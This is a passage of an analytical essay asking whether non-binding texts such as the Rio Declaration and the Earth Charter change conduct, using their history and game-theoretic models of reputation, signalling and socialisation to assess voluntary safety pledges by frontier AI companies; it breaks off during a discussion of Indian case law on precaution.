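# Do non-binding declarations change conduct? The Earth Charter, the Rio Declaration and voluntary AI safety commitments

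## What the declarations and the AI pledges are

The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development and the Earth Charter set out principles for how people and governments should treat the environment and one another. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. An independent commission issued the Earth Charter in 2000, and anyone may endorse it. Neither text is a treaty, and lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms or promises meant to guide conduct without creating a legally enforceable duty.

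Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier AI developers) have made safety promises with much the same legal status as the Earth Charter and the Rio Declaration. The two environmental texts have had decades to change what people do, so their record offers some basis for guessing how much the AI promises will change conduct.

### How one proposal became two declarations

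Both texts go back to a 1987 recommendation by the UN's World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission's report that year, *Our Common Future*, put the term "sustainable development" into general use. According to the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (2012), a procedural history of the declaration, the commission wanted states to consolidate and extend the relevant legal principles in a new charter, and it supplied draft principles. Maurice Strong, the Canadian secretary general of the Rio conference, took up the idea in 1990 and proposed that governments adopt an Earth Charter at the conference.

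Governments could not agree on what such a charter was for. The clearest account of the split is in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (Chee, 2012). Chee sat in on the developing countries' meetings and then joined Malaysia's delegation, so the account gives one side's view. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia wanted something short and inspirational. China and the Group of 77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the UN, wanted a declaration that tied environmental duties to a right to development and held rich countries responsible for their larger share of the damage. When the Canadians said that every child in the world should be able to understand the charter and put it at the top of the bed, the spokesman for the Group of 77 and China replied that millions of children had no bed to hang a poetic charter over.

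Southern governments also worried that a list of green principles would bring new restrictions on them. Every delegation had accepted that the text was non-binding, so these governments probably expected somebody to use it anyway.

The dispute extended to the title. In a United Nations list of documents from the talks, the title of the chairman's consolidated draft begins with "Earth Charter", followed by a colon and a slash, each in its own square brackets, and then "The Rio". Diplomats use square brackets to mark wording still in dispute. *Summary report, 2 March* (Bernstein, Chasek and Goree, 1992) still used the name "Earth Charter/Rio Declaration" in the spring of 1992.

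The last preparatory session, in New York, lasted five weeks, and procedural deadlocks took up almost two of them. Delegates then agreed to work from the draft of the Group of 77 and China, which helps explain why, by Chee's count, 20 of the final 27 principles rest on their proposals. A smaller group made progress on several ideas that were later taken up in law, including the "polluter pays" principle (whoever pollutes should bear the cost), environmental impact assessment, and the precautionary approach, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protective measures. On 1 April the session's chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, took over the negotiations himself. He called the result a package so delicate that any amendment could unravel it.

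The conference's main committee approved the Rio Declaration by acclamation on 10 June, and the conference adopted it on 14 June. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed it and urged governments to follow it up. Governments did not sign it as they would a treaty, and no parliament had to ratify it. States took part by not objecting to the consensus, which did not commit them to any specific action by a specific date.

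Delegations seem to have differed over how much a government gave away by adopting such a text. Saudi Arabia entered formal reservations to a chapter of Agenda 21, the action programme that governments adopted alongside the Rio Declaration. The IISD's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992) remarked that these had no substantive implications, because Agenda 21 was only a statement of policy. Yet the United States also took the trouble to record reservations about two of the Rio principles, one on the right to development and the other on states' unequal responsibility for environmental damage.

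### The Earth Charter after Rio

The Rio Declaration disappointed people who had hoped for an ethical charter. *A Short History of the Earth Charter Initiative*, the movement's own account, says the declaration contains valuable principles but "falls short of the inclusive ethical vision" that many had wanted. The *History* page on the movement's website is less critical and describes the declaration as the consensus achievable at the time.

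So in 1994 Strong, who now chaired an organisation called the Earth Council, tried again without the governments. His partner was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, who was then president of the environmental group Green Cross International. They set the charter up as a civil society project, so no state had to agree to its wording, although the Dutch government provided the first funding. A commission of 23 eminent people, with Strong and Gorbachev among its chairs, oversaw the work. Steven Rockefeller, an American professor of religion and ethics, led the drafting committee, which began in January 1997 and took three years. It circulated full drafts in 1997 and 1999, gathered comments through 45 national committees and several regional conferences, and reviewed more than 200 earlier declarations by civil society groups. The commission approved the final text in Paris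 in March 2000 and launched it at the Peace Palace in The Hague on 29 June.

The finished charter has 16 main principles and 61 supporting ones, nearly three times as many in total as the Rio Declaration. They fall under four headings that run from respect for the "community of life" to democracy, non-violence and peace. The charter is no longer the short text that the Canadians had wanted for children's bedrooms.

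Anyone can endorse the Earth Charter, including schools, cities, companies and ministries. Endorsement here means a public statement of support for a text, with or without a promise to do anything specific. UNESCO and several thousand other organisations have endorsed the charter. By 2008 the movement had begun to stress that endorsers should also engage with it in practice, for instance by using it as a framework for assessment. This is still far from a defined duty, so an endorser who does little breaks no clear promise.

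The two texts also have different claims to authority. The Rio Declaration has the consent of governments, which the Earth Charter lacks. The Charter's promoters point instead to their consultation, which they describe as the most open ever held for an international document, though they are not neutral judges of that. The two texts share an origin and a subject, but they differ in length, breadth and intended audience as well as in government backing, so if one turns out to have had more influence, government backing is only one possible explanation.

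### The promises of AI companies

AI companies have mostly made voluntary commitments, which are public promises to act in a stated way without a legal duty to do so. These formally go further than endorsements because the company agrees to do something. The main ones follow in chronological order.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test their products before release. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) has the full list.

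Also in 2023, companies began to publish their own safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and which safeguards they will then apply. A framework typically contains capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if those safeguards are not in place.

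At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish such a framework before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy from AGORA, contains the full wording.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pact at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) called the pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier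 Responsibilities" and noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

The latest text dates from 4 December 2026, when the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes discussions on international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles. They grew out of a meeting between AI leaders and King Charles III in September. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but no signatories. The participants worked out the text in confidential discussions, a very different method from the Earth Charter's.

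These texts differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could tell whether someone had broken them. An outsider can easily check whether a company that promised at Seoul to publish a framework before the French summit did so. One of the Dumfries House Principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), and a company and its critics could argue for years over whether it had complied. The goal of "a new and equitable global partnership" in the preamble of the United Nations' *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is similarly hard to check.

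### Compliance and effectiveness

Even where a breach would be easy to spot, counting who kept a promise does not show whether the promise changed anyone's conduct. Compliance means that a signatory's conduct matches the wording of the text, while effectiveness is the change in conduct that the text caused, compared with what would have happened without it.

Suppose 100 companies sign a promise to publish a yearly report on their pollution, and a year later 90 of them publish one. Compliance is 90 per cent. But if their big customers were already demanding such reports, and the same 90 would have published without the promise, then the promise had no effect.

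Now add 100 companies that did not sign, of which 40 publish a report. A careless analyst compares 90 with 40 and credits the promise with a gain of 50 percentage points. The sum behind that comparison is

$$\underbrace{90 - 40}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{(90 - 90)}_{\text{effect of the promise}} + \underbrace{(90 - 40)}_{\text{selection}}$$

where the middle term is what the signers did minus what they would have done without signing, and the last term is the gap that would have separated signers from non-signers in any case. All 50 points sit in the last term. This is the selection effect, the error that arises when those who sign would have behaved differently from the others anyway. It is a serious worry with voluntary texts, because the cheapest promise to make is one that describes what you already do.

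Low compliance can also hide a real effect. Suppose only 30 of 100 signers keep a much more demanding promise, and only 5 would have done what it required anyway. A newspaper would correctly report that 70 per cent of signatories broke their word, but the promise would still have changed the conduct of 25 companies, 25 more than in the case with 90 per cent compliance.

Nobody can observe what the signers would have done without signing, so researchers compare their conduct with their own earlier conduct or with that of similar organisations that did not sign. Experiments instead compare people who make a promise with people randomly assigned not to make one. None of these comparisons is perfect. For example, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a promise from that of a new law introduced in the same year.

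Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, months before they promised to do so in the Seoul pledge. An auditor can fairly mark them as compliant on that point, but the pledge cannot be why they first published the frameworks, and at most it made the frameworks harder to withdraw.

A declaration may change other texts, conduct or results. It changes texts when a legislature copies a principle into a statute or a company writes it into a contract. (Lawyers call it hardening when a soft-law norm passes into a treaty, statute, contract or court ruling.) It changes conduct when it leads officials to refuse a permit they would otherwise have granted or a company to delay a product. It changes results when it leads to cleaner rivers or fewer accidents with AI systems. Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. In the pollution example, a parliament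 could make the yearly reports compulsory and every company could publish one while the river stayed as dirty as before.

Evidence about texts is usually the easiest to collect. Documents sit in archives and can be searched for borrowed phrases, whereas a river may get cleaner for many reasons, which makes it hard to credit a declaration. It is therefore tempting to answer the question about conduct with evidence about wording, especially when studying AI companies, because the main thing they promised at Seoul was to publish a document. A company can fully keep that part of the promise without changing how it tests its models.

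## How an unenforceable promise could change conduct

A declaration that no court will enforce can still change conduct if breaking it harms the signatories in some other way, or if they come to believe in it. Most of the theory concerns states, which have never had a world police force to enforce their agreements. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, note that even treaties are weakly enforced, and argue that soft law works through the same pressures, but less strongly.

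Political scientists often grade a rule on three scales: obligation (whether it binds in law), precision (how exactly it specifies the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret it and settle disputes). The Seoul pledge created no legal obligation and gave no outside body the power to rule on breaches, but it set a precise deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Earth Charter ranks low on all three scales.

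### Why choose a promise that does not bind?

Guzman and Meyer remark that it would be surprising if General Motors made an agreement with its major suppliers that no court could enforce. Governments regularly make such agreements. The cynical explanation is that they do not mean what they sign, but there are others.

Two governments can sincerely intend to keep an agreement and still have reason to leave it non-binding. A court can make a company that breaks a contract pay damages to the other side, but when a government breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and nobody gains what it loses. Suppose that making an agreement binding would cut the chance of a breach from 30 to 20 per cent, but raise the loss of reputation after a breach from 300 to 1,000. The expected loss would rise from 90 to 200. If avoiding a breach is worth 500 to the parties together, the lower risk is worth only 50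 to them, which is less than the 110 increase in expected loss, so they would do better to leave the agreement non-binding.

Doubt about the rule is another reason to choose a non-binding form. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, argues that this form lowers the penalty for departing from a rule, so a state can try something better without first persuading every other party to amend the text. This fits AI rather well, since nobody in 2023 could be confident of knowing the right tests for 2026 models. But the low penalty also helps a signatory who merely wants to avoid the burden of complying, and who will naturally describe the departure as an improvement.

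### Reputation

Under the reputation mechanism, a signatory keeps a promise because a visible breach would cost it future trust, business or cooperation. Let C be what a company spends or forgoes by keeping its promise. If it breaks the promise it saves C, but with probability p outsiders see the breach and trace it to the company. It then loses L, the value today of all the business and cooperation that the loss of trust will cost it in later years. Keeping the promise costs C for certain and breaking it costs pL on average, so a company that cares only about money keeps its word when

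$$C < p \times L$$

Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $200 million (C), and it loses $1,000 million (L) if outsiders notice a breach. If they would notice one breach in ten, the expected loss is $100 million and the company breaks the promise. If they would notice half of all breaches, the expected loss is $500 million and the same company, with the same values, keeps it. The choice changes at p = 0.2, where p is the probability that outsiders notice a breach.

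Precision and delegation raise p, the chance that a breach is detected. A breach is easier to identify when the promise is precise, and an outside auditor with access to a company's records will notice more than a journalist will. Guzman and Meyer expect reputation to deter too few breaches because third parties often cannot observe what happened and the injured side cannot prove it to them. If an AI company fails to publish a promised safety framework, outsiders can easily tell, but if it skips a test before releasing a model, only its staff may know.

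The condition also needs a correction before it can show whether a promise had any effect. A company caught skipping safety tests would lose some trust even if it had never promised to run them. Call that smaller loss L₀, and put it at 300. With p at 0.5, the company would run the tests without any promise as long as they cost less than 150. The promise changes what it does only if

$$p \times L_0 < C < p \times L$$

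which here means a cost between 150 and 500. Below that range the company complies and the promise deserves no credit. Above it, the company signs and cheats.

L is the weakest part of this theory. If lost trust costs a company 100 a year for ever, and it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, L is 1,000. But a chief executive who expects to leave in two years, and does not care what happens afterwards, faces a loss of only about 174, which is less than 200, and so would break the promise even if discovery were certain. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) makes the same point about governments. The state may last indefinitely, but the people who decide whether to comply have to consider the next election.

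L may also be smaller than it looks because a breach in one area need not damage trust in another. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give the example of a teenager you know who makes a mess of building your website. You would not let him teach your daughter programming, but you would still let him look after your house and pets. They argue that states likewise revise their opinion of a treaty-breaker only for agreements that are exposed to the same sort of cost and that the treaty-breaker values no more than the one it broke. A bank that buys a coding assistant might reason in the same way about a developer that published a safety report late.

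Brewster adds two objections that seem harder to answer. The first is that when a problem needs everyone's participation, excluding an offender makes it worse, so the threat to do so is not very believable. Excluding a heavy polluter from climate talks does nothing for the climate, and a government worried about AI would be unlikely to want the leading developer to leave the talks. The second is that unless somebody measures L separately, the theory fits any result, because one can always infer that L was large if a state kept its promise and small if it didn't. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* likewise calls the usual estimates vague, and says that scholars count only the loss from being excluded from future treaties.

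### When the cost depends on rivals

So far C has been a fixed number, but for competing companies it more likely depends on what the others do. A developer that delays a model for safety tests loses little if its rivals also delay theirs, but may lose its best customers if they do not. The table shows some possibilities for two similar firms.

| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise if the rival keeps it | Cost if the rival breaks it | Expected loss from a breach (pL) | Stable outcomes |
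|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little business at stake | 200 | 400 | 500 | Both keep it |
| A lot of business at stake | 200 | 800 | 500 | Both keep it, or both break it |
| Cheating pays even against an honest rival | 600 | 800 | 500 | Both break it |
| Outsiders rarely notice a breach | 200 | 800 | 100 | Both break it |

A declaration could achieve the most for the effort involved in the second row. Each firm there will keep the promise if it expects the other to, and will break it if it expects a breach, so a public signing may lead both to keep it just by changing what each expects. In the last two rows, a firm does better by breaking the promise whatever its rival does, so reassurance about the rival doesn't help.

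With more firms, there is a tipping point. If the cost of keeping the promise rises steadily from 200, when every rival keeps it, to 800, when every rival breaks it, the cost passes 500 when half of the rivals have broken it. The remaining firms keep the promise until that point, then all break it. L probably also shrinks when many firms break the promise, because disappointed customers have nowhere better to go.

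Parties can also be held to an agreement by the fear that if they break it, others will too. Guzman and Meyer credit this fear with the success of the Boundary Waters Treaty, under which Canada and the United States have managed their shared waters since 1909. Guzman and Meyer doubt that it works in large groups, since nobody expects a hundred countries to abandon an environmental agreement because one small member cheated. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so their situation is closer to that of Canada and the United States.

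Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model without promises. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the leading firm passes safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, and when it is high, the race is no longer stable.

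Their mathematics also shows when the firms themselves would be better off going slowly together. Starting level with each other and with safety research, they prefer pacing to racing if

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where λ is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is in the model, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and safety research moves half as fast, the firms prefer pacing once the risk exceeds 5 per cent a year, which is exactly the growth they give up. They may still end up racing, because at intermediate risk a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, since a cheat can then build a bigger lead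 before anyone responds. Hidden work does the same damage to a promise by lowering p.

The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is closer to the bottom rows of the table. In each round, a "safe" move advances a company by 1 step and an "unsafe" move by 1.5, and the unsafe move pays more in that round whatever the rival does. The only deterrent is the risk of losing everything at the end, which grows with every unsafe move. In a related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move. If companies behave similarly, C is highest for those trying to catch up, so they need the closest scrutiny.

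### Promises that ask for little

Signatories usually help write the promises they sign, so they can choose a C that suits them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) based the best-known argument against taking high compliance as good news on this point, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

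Downs and colleagues answer with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras choose their own music, and one that has barely rehearsed will play Haydn rather than something harder, like Mahler. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

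A fair comparison of treaties has to allow for how much each one demands. Downs and colleagues call this depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. The countries agree to cut their tariffs, and if one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the benefits of the treaty grow, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to punish for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern should hold wherever cheating becomes more tempting as the treaty gets more demanding.

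Their historical cases fit fairly well. SALT II, the 1979 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. The great powers negotiated a naval treaty in Washington in the 1920s that required much more, and several of them cheated on it. In world trade, governments took on deeper obligations in the 1990s and at the same time made it much easier to punish violators.

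The arms agreements of the late Cold War and just after are awkward cases, because they removed whole classes of missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This reply is weaker for the 1987 missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

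Guzman and Meyer make a different objection. A government may agree to more demanding terms if they are not binding, so soft law, such as a declaration, can sometimes be more demanding than hard law and change conduct more, even if fewer signatories fully comply.

### Signalling

A company may also make a promise to show others what kind of company it is. This works only if a false signal is costly. In a hypothetical market, customers cannot tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, and a company earns an extra 300 if they believe it is careful. A pledge requires each signatory to pass a yearly audit of its safety tests. The careful company already runs the tests, so the audit costs it 100 in paperwork. The careless one would have to spend 400 to appear careful.

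The careful company signs and comes out 200 ahead. The careless one would lose 100 by signing, so it stays away, and customers can now tell which is which. In general the pledge separates the two when

$$\text{cost to the careful company} < \text{gain from looking careful} < \text{cost to the careless company}$$

Without the audit, signing would cost nothing, so both companies would sign, and only a refusal would attract attention. If half of all developers are careful, a customer who learns that a company has signed should still think there is a 50% chance that it is careful.

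Even the costly pledge, though, has changed very little about how either company behaves. Signing has only a selection effect, showing which company was already careful. A larger reward could improve conduct. If customers paid 500 extra for a careful supplier, the careless company would gain by signing, and if only real tests could pass the audit, it would have to start testing. Both companies would then sign, so the pledge that reformed the careless company would no longer show which one had been careful to begin with.

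Outsiders may struggle to judge how much an AI company gives up by making a pledge. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that the credibility of such commitments is hard to assess because the tasks are complex, and that observers might learn more from what organisations routinely do. That seems right for promises about internal research. It is harder for a company to fake its hiring, its computing budget for safety work or its willingness to let auditors in than to sign a pledge it does not mean.

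### Socialisation

Explanations based on reputation and signalling assume that signatories weigh the consequences of their actions. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, contrast this "logic of consequences" with a "logic of appropriateness", in which people do what they think someone in their position ought to do. They believe that the two together produce more compliance than either alone.

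*How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) provides the standard classification: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. Coercion makes an action more or less advantageous and, broadly defined, includes the reputation mechanism. Persuasion changes what people believe to be right or true. Acculturation is pressure to fit in, which leads people to adopt the practices of a group they belong to, or would like to belong to, without necessarily weighing the merits. It may involve imitation, concern for status or discomfort at being the odd one out. Socialisation, as used here, covers persuasion and acculturation but not coercion.

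*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005), a reply to critics, argues that socialisation happens to individuals, and that the open questions are which individuals and under what conditions. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can socialise a state or a company. In an AI company, the individuals might be engineers who learned at a previous employer to test a model before releasing it, or managers who meet their counterparts at conferences and do not want to be the only ones without a safety framework. A declaration can help by giving these people a common text and a reason to meet.

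Britain's attitude to the UN's Genocide Convention is one of the few well-documented cases. Goodman and Jinks take it from the work of the legal historian Brian Simpson. In 1948 the British government thought the treaty unnecessary. No other state was so dismissive, and officials began to find the position embarrassing. Before the final vote, the attorney general warned the foreign secretary that failing to support the text would put Britain in a minority with South Africa and the Slav states. Britain voted in favour. But the Home Office was worried about extradition and political asylum, and in 1955 the Foreign Office was still complaining that the Home Office was obstructing accession.

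Goodman and Jinks see acculturation here, because the officials already accepted the case for banning genocide and were worried instead about which states they would be grouped with. The same documents could also support an explanation based on reputation, since a government protecting its good name would try to avoid embarrassment. Downs and Jones help to separate the two explanations by distinguishing two meanings of "reputation" in this literature. It can mean that others think a state honourable, or that they expect it to keep its agreements. Only damage to the second kind would obviously lose a state future deals, and nothing in the British papers that Goodman and Jinks quote suggests that officials feared losing any.

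Documents as candid as these are rare, so researchers usually have to infer the mechanism from patterns of behaviour. The most direct test is to look at conduct that outsiders can't see. A company that tests its models only to protect its reputation should be less thorough with models that it uses internally and never announces, whereas staff who believe in testing, or who regard it as what professionals do, will probably keep testing those models properly. Another clue is how a practice spreads. If reputation drives it, the companies with the most to lose from bad publicity should adopt it first. If socialisation drives it, a company should become more likely to start testing after it hires people from one that tests, even when its customers and regulators have not changed. The hiring pattern is ambiguous evidence, though, because a company that has already decided to start testing will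 also hire testers.

Persuasion and acculturation also produce different behaviour. People who are persuaded of a principle can apply it to cases the text never mentioned, while people who only want to fit in may copy just the visible part, a pattern known as decoupling. Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, discuss the objection that acculturation could entrench non-compliance in this way. The equivalent for AI would be an industry in which every company has a safety framework but none consults it before a release.

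### Indirect routes, and the case that pledges forestall regulation

A declaration can also affect conduct through people who never signed it, or by settling details that few people care much about. The easiest case is coordination, where everyone wants to do the same thing and only needs to know what it is. Guzman and Meyer cite an agreement under which 27 maritime authorities harmonise their inspections of ships in port. Nobody has much reason to depart from a common procedure once it exists, so making it binding would add little. A shared format for reporting AI safety test results might work the same way, but a shared promise to delay profitable models would not, unless the companies were already in the second row of the earlier table.

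When a minister or chief executive has publicly endorsed a principle, campaigners, employees and members of parliament can put pressure on them by quoting it back. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc did this with the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding 1975 declaration whose human rights passages their governments had accepted. This depends on groups being free and organised enough to do it, or at least brave enough. Some scholars think that campaigners generally prefer binding agreements because they expect them to be more effective and to offer more chances to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer are less sure, because experienced campaigners would have noticed by now if non-binding agreements sometimes served them better.

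A declaration may also serve as a draft for later law. Even without new legislation, a court can use it to interpret a binding rule, much as American judges consult congressional committee reports, which are not themselves law. In these ways, a declaration might have a large effect decades later even if its first signatories ignored it.

The opposing claim is that pledges keep binding rules away. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, allow for both possibilities, treating soft law as an alternative to hard law, a complement to it or an antagonist. The suspicion is natural when an industry writes its own promises, because a company that fears a strict law has good reason to offer a mild pledge first, and a government with other priorities has good reason to accept it.

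A pledge can do harm in this way even if every signatory keeps it. Suppose that a law would add 100 units of safety testing across an industry, that a pledge would add 20, and that without a pledge parliament has an even chance of passing the law. The expected gain without a pledge is 50. If the pledge reduces the chance of a law to 20 per cent, the expected gain is

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 20 = 36$$

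and the public would have been better off without it. The pledge does net harm whenever it pushes the chance of a law below 37.5 per cent. Of course, the result depends on the numbers. If parliament was never going to act, or would have passed a bad law, the 20 units are a gain.

This kind of harm is also hard to detect. A missing law affects signers and non-signers alike, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal it and may even make the signers look good. Researchers would have to compare countries or industries that had pledges with similar ones that did not, or find lawmakers who gave the pledge as their reason for holding back. Pledges can also build support for a law. A company that has kept an expensive promise while its rivals cheated may start to want a law, since it would impose the same cost on them.

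### What each mechanism predicts

These explanations are compatible, and several may apply to the same declaration. They do lead to different expectations about what a researcher should find.

| Mechanism | What one should observe if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Signatories keep visible promises better than hidden ones, and compliance falls when the cost rises or outsiders stop checking | Equally good compliance where nobody can look |
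| Rivals' conduct | Breaches come in clusters, soon after a competitor's breach | Companies keep or break promises regardless of their competitors |
| Shallow commitment | Compliance is high, but conduct follows the same trend before and after signing | A clear change at the time of signing that nothing else explains |
| Signalling | Signatories were already more careful than others, and customers or regulators treat them better afterwards | Careless companies sign just as readily |
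| Socialisation | Practices spread through hiring and professional ties, and continue unobserved | Adoption follows public exposure only, and stops when scrutiny does |
| Focal point | Signatories quickly converge on one procedure and stay with it unmonitored | Signatories keep their separate procedures |
| Domestic lever | Conduct changes most where independent groups campaign with the text | The same change where no such groups exist |
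| Draft for later law | Statutes, contracts or rulings take up the text's distinctive wording | Later law draws its wording from elsewhere |
| Forestalling regulation | Pledges appear when a law threatens, and bills then stall | Lawmakers regulate pledged subjects as soon as comparable ones |

Shallow commitment and signalling are easy to confuse because, under both, signatories may behave no differently after signing. Comparing signatories with the companies that did not sign helps tell the two apart. If those companies were just as careful, the promise required too little to distinguish anyone, but if they were clearly less careful, signing was an informative signal.

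## What the Rio Declaration led to

The Rio Declaration has probably had most of its influence as a source for later law. Principle 10, on the public's access to information and the courts, led to two regional treaties. Principle 15, on precaution, and Principle 17, on environmental impact assessment, appear in national law, mining contracts and the reasoning of international judges. It is less clear whether anyone behaved differently because of them.

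### From Principle 10 to two treaties

Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration gives everyone "appropriate access" to environmental information held by public authorities, a chance to take part in decisions, and effective access to courts and other means of redress. It sets no deadline for answering requests and creates no body to hear complaints. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, nevertheless calls it a trailblazer. No earlier global text had set out this idea, although the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had done some of the groundwork.

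The Aarhus Convention, which European governments and some of their neighbours adopted in Denmark in 1998, supplied details that the Rio Declaration had left out. A public authority must normally answer a request for environmental information within a month, and the person asking need not give a reason. It must let the public comment on projects such as power stations and large factories while all the options are still open, and it must take the comments into account. Anyone whose request it refuses can go to a court or another independent body, and the procedure must not be prohibitively expensive.

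Governments can settle disputes with each other by negotiation or, if both agree, by arbitration or at the International Court of Justice. Unusually, individuals and campaign groups can also complain about a government to a committee of nine independent members. The committee hears both sides and publishes findings, but it cannot impose fines. The member governments decide whether to endorse the findings when they meet, every four years. Clement, in *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, quotes the convention's description of these arrangements as "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative".

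Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, counts more than 90 findings by the committee in just over 20 years and considers it arguably the most effective compliance mechanism in any environmental agreement. Bechtel works for ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers likely to use such a committee, but also describes it as overburdened. One slow case makes that plausible. A complaint about the bill that prepared British law for leaving the EU has a file number from 2017, but the committee adopted its findings in October 2025, more than seven years after the bill became law. The Council of the European Union (2025) recorded concerns about these findings at the governments' meeting the following month. It also describes a position paper, planned before that meeting, that would have proposed postponing decisions on some findings because governments had too little time to prepare.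 The number of findings therefore doesn't show how many governments changed anything in response.

Latin America and the Caribbean took longer. At the 2012 UN conference in Rio, known as Rio+20, governments from the region declared that they would work towards an agreement on applying Principle 10. They adopted one in Escazú, Costa Rica, in 2018, and it came into force in April 2021. It gives authorities 30 working days to answer a request for information, with a possible extension of 10. States must also protect people who defend the environment, a duty that Principle 10 does not mention. Members of the public can take complaints to a committee here too, though ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, describes the committee's purpose as promoting implementation and supporting the member states.

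The agreement is still at an early stage. According to ECLAC's *COP 4 Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions Accelerating Treaty's Implementation*, the agreement's members have only recently approved guidelines for drawing up national implementation plans. In Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled*, one of the six people elected to represent the public says they are volunteers with other jobs and have sometimes used their own money to attend summits.

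Governments throughout the region accepted the non-binding Principle 10 in 1992, but fewer have joined the binding version. The United Nations' *Regional Agreement on Access to Information, Public Participation and Justice* (2025) shows 24 signatories and 17 parties in April 2025, and Kris Yotam Wiki's *Escazú Agreement* lists 18 parties, a little over half of the 33 countries that could join. Costa Rica, where governments adopted the text, is not on the list. Chile helped to lead the negotiations but then declined to sign, and joined only in 2022 under a new president. The countries that joined may well be those whose officials were already more willing to answer requests, so a simple comparison with the others would run into the selection effect.

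### Precaution and impact assessment in court

Principle 15 asks states to apply a "precautionary approach" according to their capabilities. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The best-known national ruling on precaution is the Supreme Court of India's *Vellore Citizens Welfare Forum vs Union Of India & Ors* (1996). A citizens' group complained that tanneries in Tamil Nadu were releasing untreated waste into fields and the River Palar. According to its petition, a survey of 13 villages found pollution in 350 of 467 wells. The court held that the precautionary principle and the "polluter pays" principle were part of Indian law, relying mainly on the constitution and existing statutes. It imposed a fine of 10,000 rupees on each of the more than 900 tanneries in five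 districts, gave them until the end of November to install treatment equipment, and told officials to close any that had not obtained the pollution board's consent by mid-December.

The court's version of precaution was stricter than Rio's. It left out the condition that measures should be cost-effective and added a rule that developers must prove their activities harmless.

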